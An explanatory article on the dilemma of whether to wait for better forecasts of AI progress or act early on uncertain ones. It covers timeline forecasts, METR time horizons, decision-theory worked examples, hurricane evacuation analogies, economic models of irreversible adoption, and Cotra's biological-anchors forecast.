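# The forecasting catch-22: better models of AI progress first, or earlier action on uncertain forecasts

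## What the dilemma is and where the name comes from

The forecasting catch-22 is a problem in planning for powerful artificial intelligence. Anyone who wants to prepare for such AI needs to know roughly when it will come, and finding out uses up time that the preparation may need. Michelle Ma, who works on AI governance, set the problem out in June 2025 in four steps:

- If powerful AI is likely to arrive soon, people have to act quickly.
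- To know whether that is likely, they need good models of AI progress.
- Good models are slow to build and slow to check.
- Whoever is busy with the model is not acting, or persuading anyone else to act, and may finish too late.

The phrase "catch-22" comes from Joseph Heller's 1961 novel, in which an airman can escape combat duty by being insane, but proves himself sane by asking. Ma's version is looser than Heller's because it doesn't rule out a good forecast. Suppose, though, that building and checking a model takes two years. That delay matters little if powerful AI is thirty years off, but uses up two-thirds of the available time if it is three years off, and nobody knows beforehand which is true.

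Ma was replying to titotal, a pseudonymous critic who had objected to people basing life decisions on *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published this scenario of very fast AI progress in April 2025. Much of the later argument is about the group's forecasts, so it helps to learn its terms first.

### What a forecast consists of

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. People with "short timelines" think AI will probably be able to do most expert mental work within a few years.

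A forecast's date depends heavily on the stated level, or milestone. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites the gap as one reason not to rely on expert opinion.

A forecaster who is honest about uncertainty then spreads probability over many years. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Mid-2032, the date given a 50% chance, is Lifland's median forecast.

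A planner who knew only Lifland's median of 2032 would expect to have six and a half years to prepare, and would miss the 10% chance of having just eighteen months and the 10% chance that the event comes after 2085 or never. The forecast is also lopsided, with 40% of the probability in the five years before the median and another 40% in the fifty-odd years after it. Two people who share a median of 2032 can still need quite different plans if one thinks 2027 is a real possibility and the other thinks it very unlikely.

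People also confuse the median with other single dates. The modal year is the one a forecaster thinks most likely, and it can fall well before the median. The 2027 in *AI 2027* was a modal year; Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a median of 2028 at publication. Forecasters can also run a model with every input set to its median value, but the resulting date may differ from the median of all the model's runs. When The Guardian and several other newspapers reported around the start of 2026 that the group had pushed back its prediction, they compared the old modal year with the new model's median-input date. They also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's inputs. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains these errors and acknowledges that the group had not displayed its old medians or its new modal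 year prominently.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that since August 2026 the group's forecasts have assumed AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government that slowed AI down because of such a forecast would change the outcome without showing that the forecast had been wrong.

### Time horizon and coding uplift

Modellers usually forecast a milestone by extending the trend of something they can measure today. The best-known such measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task.

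METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human's time on the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon and b sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

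GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the figure does not mean that it failed half its attempts at every task of that length. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the figure also does not describe how long GPT-5 can work alone.

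The measure is also narrow. METR (2026) puts time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. METR first published its trend in spring 2025, showing a rise from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about fifty minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many readers took it as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers was five years away. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* pointed out that METR's projection concerned month-long software tasks, which are tidier than most jobs.

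Coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers, is closer to what forecasters want to know. At an uplift of 2, an engineer does in one day what used to take two. An uplift of 1 means no help, so Lifland and colleagues track (uplift − 1) and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at that time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI takes over coding entirely. On these estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would take over coding in May 2028.

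The starting value is the weakest part of the estimate. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its choice of participants had biased the result downward. Staff at the AI company Anthropic had reported about 4 in an internal survey, but people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting value of 4 brings the date forward to autumn 2027, and 1.04 pushes it back to spring 2030.

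### The milestones

Three milestones recur in these forecasts, and their names are confusingly alike.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Where it is the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | On 5% of its computing budget, a company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer | The April 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027* |
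| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The group's forecasts from December 2025 to August 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner lose all its human researchers than keep the world's best human researchers without AI | The group's November 2026 forecast |

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets a demanding standard for the Superhuman Coder. Thirty times as many workers, each thirty times as fast, would produce 900 times the output of the human team, even if every human matched the best. The Automated Coder only has to be worth more than the people it replaces, so a forecaster whose beliefs stay the same should give it an earlier date.

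The Superhuman AI Researcher must meet the standard for an Automated Coder, so it cannot arrive before it. It also needs what forecasters call research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder as mid-2028. By November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, thought the Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027. The November date is about a year earlier even though it is for the harder milestone, so the change of view was larger than the gap between the dates.

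The group usually uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean something even broader, an AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

### How to check a model

Ma's third step says that good models take time to check. How much time depends on the kind of check, which forecasters call validation.

The quickest way to check a model is to see how well it fits past data. METR compared several curves against time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An analyst can do this in an afternoon once the data exist. But curves that agree about the past can diverge afterwards. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and METR notes that tiny differences in the data then lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

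Checking the code and the assumptions takes longer, weeks or months, and depends on someone choosing to do it. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 that their program had used a wrong formula to fill in the years before full coding automation. In their worked example, the program calculated that AI sped up progress by a factor of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The error moved the model's median by about nine months.

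Assumptions can move the forecast much more. Forecasters disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will come more easily than the last, and by how much. According to METR, changing the one parameter for this in the AI Futures Project's model can shift the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to estimate that parameter. An outsider who finds such a parameter learns how fragile the forecast is, but not which value is right.

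To test a forecast, a forecaster writes down what should happen by certain dates, waits, and compares that with what does happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, ten months after their scenario came out, and found that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. With data up to July, they raised that estimate to about 75%.

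Waiting is the slowest way to check a model, because no amount of money or staff can make future data arrive sooner. It is also the most informative. The builders could not have tuned their model, even unconsciously, to data that did not exist yet, and comparing its forecasts with events also tests what they left out of it. In August 2026, the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from a METR report on Anthropic that it was. The three-month wait exposed a fault that had remained in the model despite a rebuild and extensive inspection.

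Even so, it is rarely clear whose forecast was right. METR's own estimate of the total speed-up at Anthropic was a factor of about 2, with anything from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising. Some disagreements also remain after a prediction proves correct. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still differ by decades on timelines, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of real ability.

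More data may not narrow the forecast, either. The AI Futures Project, asked how much another year would help, said that uncertainty should shrink on average but could easily grow, because a year of slow progress would spread the remaining probability over a longer future. The prediction people care about most, the date of the milestone, can be checked only when there is no time left to prepare.

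### Two ways of being wrong

People who decide before the forecast is settled can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, where they act on short timelines that prove wrong, and a missed warning, where they fail to act on short timelines that prove right.

A decision can look wrong afterwards without having been a bad one. Someone who prepared in December 2025 for Lifland's 10% chance of automated coding by mid-2027 should have expected a 90% chance of looking like an alarmist. Whether the preparation was sensible depends on the resources it took and how much it would have helped if automated coding had arrived by then.

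The dilemma takes a different form for each group that faces it. Researchers choose between problems they might solve in two years and foundational work that needs ten. Funders can spend now or hold the money until they know more. Legislators have to allow for lead time, the gap between deciding on a measure and its taking effect, so if a parliament waits for clear evidence, its law may not take effect until some years later. AI companies decide whether to hold back a model or pay for safeguards while competitors carry on. Individuals decide whether to leave a degree for a job in AI safety, or put off buying a house.

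Those who face this dilemma do not all bear the consequences of their own mistakes. A student who drops out because of a false alarm suffers most of the harm. If a company or a legislature misses a warning, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, and if a legislature acts on a false alarm, the harm falls on the firms it regulates.

One response is to look for plans that would work despite either error. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and also plans that assume the crucial events will come in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't. Ma doubted that good plans of this sort exist in AI governance, because the steps that are politically possible in the next five years differ so much from those possible over several decades.

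## When waiting for a better forecast is worth the delay

A planner deciding whether to act now or study first has to compare how much the study would improve the decision, on average, with the share of the action's benefit that would be lost by waiting. The first quantity is called the value of information.

### A worked example

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a government can set up an emergency programme to prepare for powerful AI. The programme costs 15 units and prevents a loss of 100 units if timelines are short, but prevents nothing if they are long. The government's advisers put the probability of short timelines at 0.2.

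If the government acts now, it can expect to gain

0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5

Acting is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0, even though there is an 80% chance that the money achieves nothing. On average, the programme's benefits exceed its cost whenever the probability of short timelines is above 15%.

Now suppose that researchers offer a perfect study, one that always gives the right answer but takes time. Call the share of the benefit lost in the meantime d. If d is 0.3, the late programme prevents a loss of 70 instead of 100. The government will start the programme only if the answer is "short", which has a probability of 0.2, so waiting is worth

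0.2 × (100 × (1 − d) − 15) = 17 − 20d

If the study causes no delay, it raises the expected gain from 5 to 17, because the government avoids spending 15 in the cases where the programme is useless. If delay loses a fraction d of the programme's benefit, the expected gain from waiting is 17 − 20d, which is more than the 5 from acting now as long as d is below 0.6.

Nobody can offer a perfect study of AI timelines, though. Take one that is right 70% of the time, whether timelines are short or long. The answer "short" can then come about in two ways:

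- Timelines are short and the study is right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- Timelines are long and the study is wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

The probability of a "short" answer is therefore 0.38, and such an answer is correct in 0.14/0.38, or 37%, of cases. That is well above 15%, so the government acts. After a "long" answer, the probability of short timelines is 0.06/0.62, or about 10%, and the government does nothing. Waiting for this study is worth

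0.14 × 100 × (1 − d) − 0.38 × 15 = 8.3 − 14d

This is more than 5 only if d is below about 0.24. If the programme's benefit falls evenly to zero over five years, the government should wait up to three years for a perfect study, but only about fourteen months for one that is right 70% of the time.

If the probability of short timelines rises to 0.4, acting now is worth 25. A "long" result from the 70% study would lower that probability to 0.12/0.54, or 22%, but the government would still go ahead because 22% is above 15%. Since it would act whatever the study found, the study is worth nothing, even if it is free and immediate, and any delay is a loss. Waiting for the perfect study is now worth 34 − 40d, which exceeds 25 only if d is below about 0.23.

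A study has value only if at least one of its possible results would change what the planner does. With these costs and benefits, a study that is right 70% of the time can do that only if the starting probability is between about 7% and 29%. Below 7%, the probability stays under the 15% threshold even after a "short" answer, and above 29%, it stays over the threshold even after a "long" answer.

The value of d is also easy to get wrong. Delay does damage only if AI arrives early, because the programme is useless if timelines are long, so d has to be estimated for the early case. A planner who works from the median date, and assumes that a year's study uses up only a tenth of the time until then, will set d far too low.

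### Lead time, and what hurricanes show about it

Much of the harm from delay comes from the time it takes to prepare an action. If AI is three years away and a programme takes two years to set up, a study that finishes after the first year is too late to help, however accurate it is. The longer an action takes to prepare, the earlier any study meant to inform it has to finish.

Emergency managers on the American coast face this trade-off every hurricane season, with far better data. Forecasts of a storm's track improve as it approaches, but an evacuation can take days. In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr simulated 10,000 storms using a model built from 53 years of hurricane tracks. For each of three cities, they set the alarm threshold low enough to catch 90% of the storms that would hit, then calculated the share of threatening storms that would trigger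 preparations but miss the city. With 24 hours' notice, that share was 36% for Norfolk, Virginia, and 48% for Miami.

Regnier and Harr then imagine an official in each of those cities facing a Category 3 hurricane that is forecast to arrive in 36 hours, with a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds. In Miami, the forecast will hardly improve over the next 12 hours, so it could make sense to order the evacuation at once. In Norfolk, it will improve dramatically, so the official could wait 12 hours and, if the worst happens, order a hurried evacuation.

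People planning for AI have no comparable record of how quickly forecasts improve. The AI Futures Project thinks another year of data could easily widen its uncertainty, which suggests that these planners are closer to Miami's position than to Norfolk's.

Caution produces many false alarms even with good data. Regnier calculated in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* that officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be unnecessary, and over 90% in some places. A string of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that the officials chose badly, although each one costs money and may make people slower to leave next time.

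Officials can also reduce the lead time they need for an evacuation. By the same calculation, cutting it from 72 to 48 hours for big population centres could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) used National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that in some regions every six hours cut from the lead time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%. Faster evacuation, like a better forecasting model, gives officials a more accurate forecast to act on, because they can wait longer before deciding.

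### Deciding how long to study

In the worked example, the planner needed only the advisers' current estimate, 0.2, to work out how long to wait. The catch-22 was therefore not circular in that case, because the planner didn't need a good forecast to know whether there was time to make one.

The statistician Abraham Wald turned this idea into a general method during the Second World War, for inspectors who had to accept or reject batches of munitions. Inspectors had usually tested a fixed number of items. Under Wald's method, called sequential analysis, they reviewed the evidence after each item. They accepted or rejected the batch as soon as the evidence crossed one of two limits set in advance, and otherwise tested another item.

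The government in the example can do the same, with limits of 7% and 29%. Its starting probability of 20% is between the limits, so a first study is worth considering. If the answer is "short", the probability rises to 37% and the government should stop studying and act. If the answer is "long", the probability falls to 10%, which is still between the limits. A second study of the same quality could raise it back to 20%, and the programme would then be worth starting if the two studies together had used up less than a quarter of its benefit. A second "long" would lower the probability to about 4%, and the government could drop the matter until something new turned up.

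*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a general rule for a firm considering whether to build a factory. The firm should go ahead only if delay would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. A bad estimate will still lead to a bad answer, but people can apply the rule today, before they have a better model of AI progress.

A planner can often do better than either act or wait. Suppose the 70% study would take long enough to cost 40% of the programme's benefit, mainly because the government would only then start drafting rules and hiring staff. Waiting is worth 8.3 − 14 × 0.4 = 2.7, so acting now, at 5, is better. Now let the government spend an extra 2 on drafting and hiring while the study runs, so that it can start almost at once and the delay costs only 5% of the benefit. This plan is worth

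8.3 − 14 × 0.05 − 2 = 5.6

which beats both acting and waiting. The advantage disappears if the groundwork costs more than about 2.6, or if the delay comes from something that preparation can't shorten. Conditional commitments, where someone promises in advance to act if a stated sign of danger appears, are another way of saving time later.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Economists worked out in the 1970s how the value of waiting changes when a decision is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a stretch of wild land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) restate the argument in *Quasi-Option Value* as a choice over two periods.

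Suppose building on the land brings in 10 this year. There is a 0.6 probability that it will bring in a further 50 from next year, and a 0.4 probability that the wilderness will turn out to have been precious and building on it will mean a loss of 60. These later outcomes average 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 6. An owner who plans with that average will build now, since building now is worth 10 + 6 = 16, compared with 6 for building next year.

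But suppose the owner will know by next year which case it is. If they wait, they will build only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30. Building now is still worth 16, because the owner can't act on the news once the building is there. Arrow and Fisher called the 24 that the owner had overlooked (30 minus 6) the quasi-option value. Henry reached the same conclusion that year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), using the example of a ring road through the forests around Paris. He found that people who plan with averages make irreversible choices too often.

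The rule allows irreversible action. If building brought in 25 this year instead of 10, building now would be worth 31, slightly more than waiting.

Irreversibility can be a reason to act early as well as a reason to wait. The OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the costs of a policy and the harm it prevents can be irreversible. A company that publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers that make it work, cannot get them back, so it has a reason to delay publication until the risks are clearer. A student who leaves a degree may not be able to return, which is a reason to put off leaving. A government that hires safety inspectors can dismiss them later and lose only the salaries it has paid, but if it needs inspectors and has none, it may never be able to repair the damage, which is a reason to hire them early.

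Technologies also become harder to change over time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the worked example, this means that the study's accuracy and the losses from delay both rise with time, and there may be no point at which the study is accurate and the losses are still small. Collingridge advised relying less on foresight by choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct if they turn out badly.

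### Models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have recently applied these ideas to AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a new, faster-growing technology one sector at a time. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that adopt it won't be able to switch back. As years go by without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

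In their numerical example, the probability of disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and each sector using the technology then has a 50% chance of being stuck with it. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speed up adoption later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one.

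In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a new technology that grows at 3.8% should take almost 60 years to be fully adopted. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts so much of the technology's value in the distant future that a few years' delay now makes little difference. This result holds only when the damage from a disaster would be larger than the technology's output. When the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

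Waiting is cautious in this model because the technology stays out of use while people learn, but it is risky in the worked example, where AI companies carry on while the government studies. An argument for patience can therefore support either strict regulation of AI or a delay in regulating it, depending on whether AI companies carry on during the wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that evidence about the danger arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops that assumption. Gans's model has two periods, and wider use in the first raises the chance of discovering any harm before the second.

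Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 40. A planner who could learn nothing from using it would adopt it only if the probability of harm were below 25%. A planner who will learn from using it, and can then withdraw it, should adopt it everywhere at any probability up to 40%. Between 25% and 40%, this planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful.

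If adoption is irreversible, partial adoption can be best. At a probability of exactly 25%, adopting AI everywhere and adopting it nowhere are both worth 0 on average. Adopting it in half the economy is worth about 1.9, because that gives a fair chance of discovering the harm while the other half can still avoid adopting it. Gans recommended something similar to general readers in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), calling for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

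In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann distinguished learning that requires some development first from learning that doesn't. An oil company can find out whether there is oil under the seabed only by drilling, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought environmental questions were more often of the second kind.

Developers can test an AI model for some dangerous abilities before they release it, but its effects on schools or employment appear only once people use it. Learning from use is also an option only if the harm is survivable. In Gans's model, if the damage is 1,000 instead of 40, the planner should experiment only when the probability of harm is below 2%.

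These models measure the harm of delay as lost output. Bostrom (2026) also counts the deaths of people whom superintelligence might have saved had it come sooner, and compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If only the interests of people already alive count, Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many parameter settings in the model, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This argument counts against slowing AI down, but it has much less bearing on precautions such as hiring inspectors, which can go ahead alongside development.

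### When to do safety work, and when to pay for it

The economists' models start from a technology that already exists. People who work on AI safety have to decide what to do before it arrives, without knowing how long they have. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed their problem in 2014 in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.)

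Ord's main reason to work later is nearsightedness, meaning that someone who studies a distant danger may pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or do work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done nearer the time. Other kinds of work are worth more the earlier they happen. It is better to correct a mistaken course early, people who train sooner can use their training for longer, and an hour spent recruiting people could yield a hundred hours of their work later. Some research also has to go through many stages in order, so extra staff can't make up for a late start.

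Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on growth, training and working out priorities, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. For the forecast behind this advice, Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. In 2026, Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. The milestones differ a little, but on these figures the date has barely moved while the time left has halved, so by Ord's reasoning a much larger share of effort should now go to direct work.

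That newer figure comes from Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, in which Ord argues that most people should spread their probability widely over many years rather than hold short or long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many have wide ranges themselves. Ord's own 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. It would be a mistake to pick the most convenient date within such a range. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as normal just because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Ord thinks it is also a mistake to wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until events are so close that only crude responses are left.

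Ord applies this to slow projects such as a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, Ord guesses it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

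The 80% depends on whose forecast one uses. Kokotajlo's distribution, which Ord reproduces, has a median AGI date of 2030. Anyone who accepts that forecast should expect a book begun in 2026 to keep less than half its value.

The same question arises for money as for labour. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) model a single funder that wants to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. The funder can spend its capital on safety research or on influence over AI developers, or invest it to spend later. Cook and Corlouer calculated the best average share of capital to spend per year from 2022 to 2030 for nine combinations of timeline and difficulty.

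| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

Funders at the time were spending at most 3%. Every figure in the table is higher, so a funder in 2022 who trusted the model could have concluded that spending was too low without first working out when AGI would arrive.

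A better forecast would have helped funders decide how much more to spend, especially if safety is hard. In that case, the model's best spending rate falls from 35% to 5% as the median forecast for AGI moves from 2030 to 2050, compared with a fall from 25% to 15% if safety is easy. Late warnings are also valuable in the model. If funders learn that AGI is six months away and can still spend a tenth of their money, the model's measure of success is 36% higher than with no warning. With a year's notice and a fifth of the money, it is 56% higher.

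Cook and Corlouer stress that the inputs are guesses and encourage readers to substitute their own. One of their guesses, that the money available would at first grow by 20% a year, soon proved wrong. They had named the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as an important funder, and FTX filed for bankruptcy eighteen days after they published.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development go further and argue that changes in timelines rarely affect a good plan. In their view, a plan that needs rethinking every time a company releases a new model was too fragile to begin with. They also think that many people treat the median date as a deadline and abandon good projects for quicker but worse ones. The worked example partly supports them, because a government whose estimate rises from 40% to 50%, or from 2% to 5%, has no reason to act differently. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't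 Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that work aimed at AI arriving early can train researchers who will be useful if it arrives later.

But someone who moves from 10% to 20% has crossed the threshold at which the programme is worth its cost, and should change course completely. Most officials have thought far less about AI than the campaigners have and may well be below that threshold, so a forecast can change what they do even if it changes nothing for committed campaigners.

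### Whether soft numbers can bear this arithmetic

The worked example treats 0.2 as if the advisers had measured it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to that kind of number in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count how often similar things have happened, as insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction by AI has happened. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or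 more, while a quarter of the professional forecasters put it at close to zero.

A good track record isn't enough to show which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are equally good, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. It would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show from their scores that this forecaster is worse.

Their essay is about the probability of extinction. The objection is somewhat weaker for timelines, because forecasters can measure trends in AI ability and compare their predictions with events within months, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did. It is stronger for the other numbers in the worked example, because nobody has a sound method for estimating how large the loss would be or how much of it the programme would prevent.

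Even if nobody names a probability, the government still has to decide whether to set up the programme. If it declines, it is acting as though the chance of short timelines were below 15%. It is often easier to judge whether a probability is above or below a threshold than to give an exact figure. If advisers can only say "somewhere between 20% and 60%", the government can still act, because the whole range is above 15%. A range of 5% to 40% doesn't settle the decision, because it extends to both sides of the threshold, and a calculation that starts from the middle of the range would hide that. Aryeh Englander, a reader who replied to the essay, made the related point that if the forecasts are too poor to justify restricting AI, they are also too poor to show that restrictions are unnecessary. Englander would accept policies that do some good across a range of estimates of the risk.

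Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making, a method for finding plans that do reasonably well across many possible futures. Analysts test each candidate plan in thousands of simulated futures and record its regret in each, meaning how far it falls short of the best plan for that future. They then look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails badly, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again.

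In the worked example, if the government acts now, its largest regret is the 15 it spends, which it regrets if timelines are long. If it never acts, its largest regret is 85, which occurs if timelines are short. If it waits for the perfect study and loses 30% of the benefit to the delay, its largest regret is 30. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret will therefore act now, and it can decide this without using probabilities.

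Without limits, though, the same rule would have the government build defences against an alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give as an example of a danger nobody should plan for. Someone has to decide which futures are credible enough to simulate, and that is a rough judgement of probability. The method also only compares the plans that analysts give it, so it can't settle whether there are any good robust plans for AI governance, and Ma doubted that there are.

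Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of fairness. They hold that a democratic state owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it restricts, and that a forecaster's hunch does not count as one. They do not object to companies or individuals acting on such forecasts at their own expense. A government that spends a modest sum on inspectors imposes little on anyone. But if it stops developers from releasing open models because of the same forecast, the people who would have used those models lose out, and they could reasonably reject whatever evidence the government offered.

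## Biological anchors: a forecast built with years of care

From May 2019 to July 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked on a model of when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra defined transformative AI as software with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, which would mean raising world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. Cotra's report runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices. It was still a draft when Cotra discussed it in AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), published eight months after the report's release.

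Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the idea that developers could probably build transformative AI with the methods of 2020 if they had enough computation. Cotra then estimated how much computation they would need and when they could afford it.

### How much computation

Cotra measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 FLOP. Nobody knew how many it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra used the human brain, the only known general intelligence, as a guide. She estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed that an AI model would need about ten times as much. She based this partly on a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, which found human inventions less efficient than their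 natural counterparts.

Cotra used six ways of estimating how much computation it took to "train" the brain. She called them biological anchors and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What it takes as the guide | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that learns from episodes of up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
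| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with episodes of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with episodes of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The brains of all animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the last 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low, in which case she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

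The evolution figure is simple to reproduce. Most animals with neurons have been tiny, so Cotra imagined 10^21 worm-like creatures alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second, for 10^16 seconds. Multiplied together, these make 10^41. For the three brain-sized networks she used a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, and N is the number of examples it has to learn from, which grows with the size of the model. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might be months for one that learns to master new skills. Because H multiplies everything else, raising it from one second to one year increases the training computation required by a factor of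 about thirty million. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

### When developers could afford it

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out the second half of the model. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

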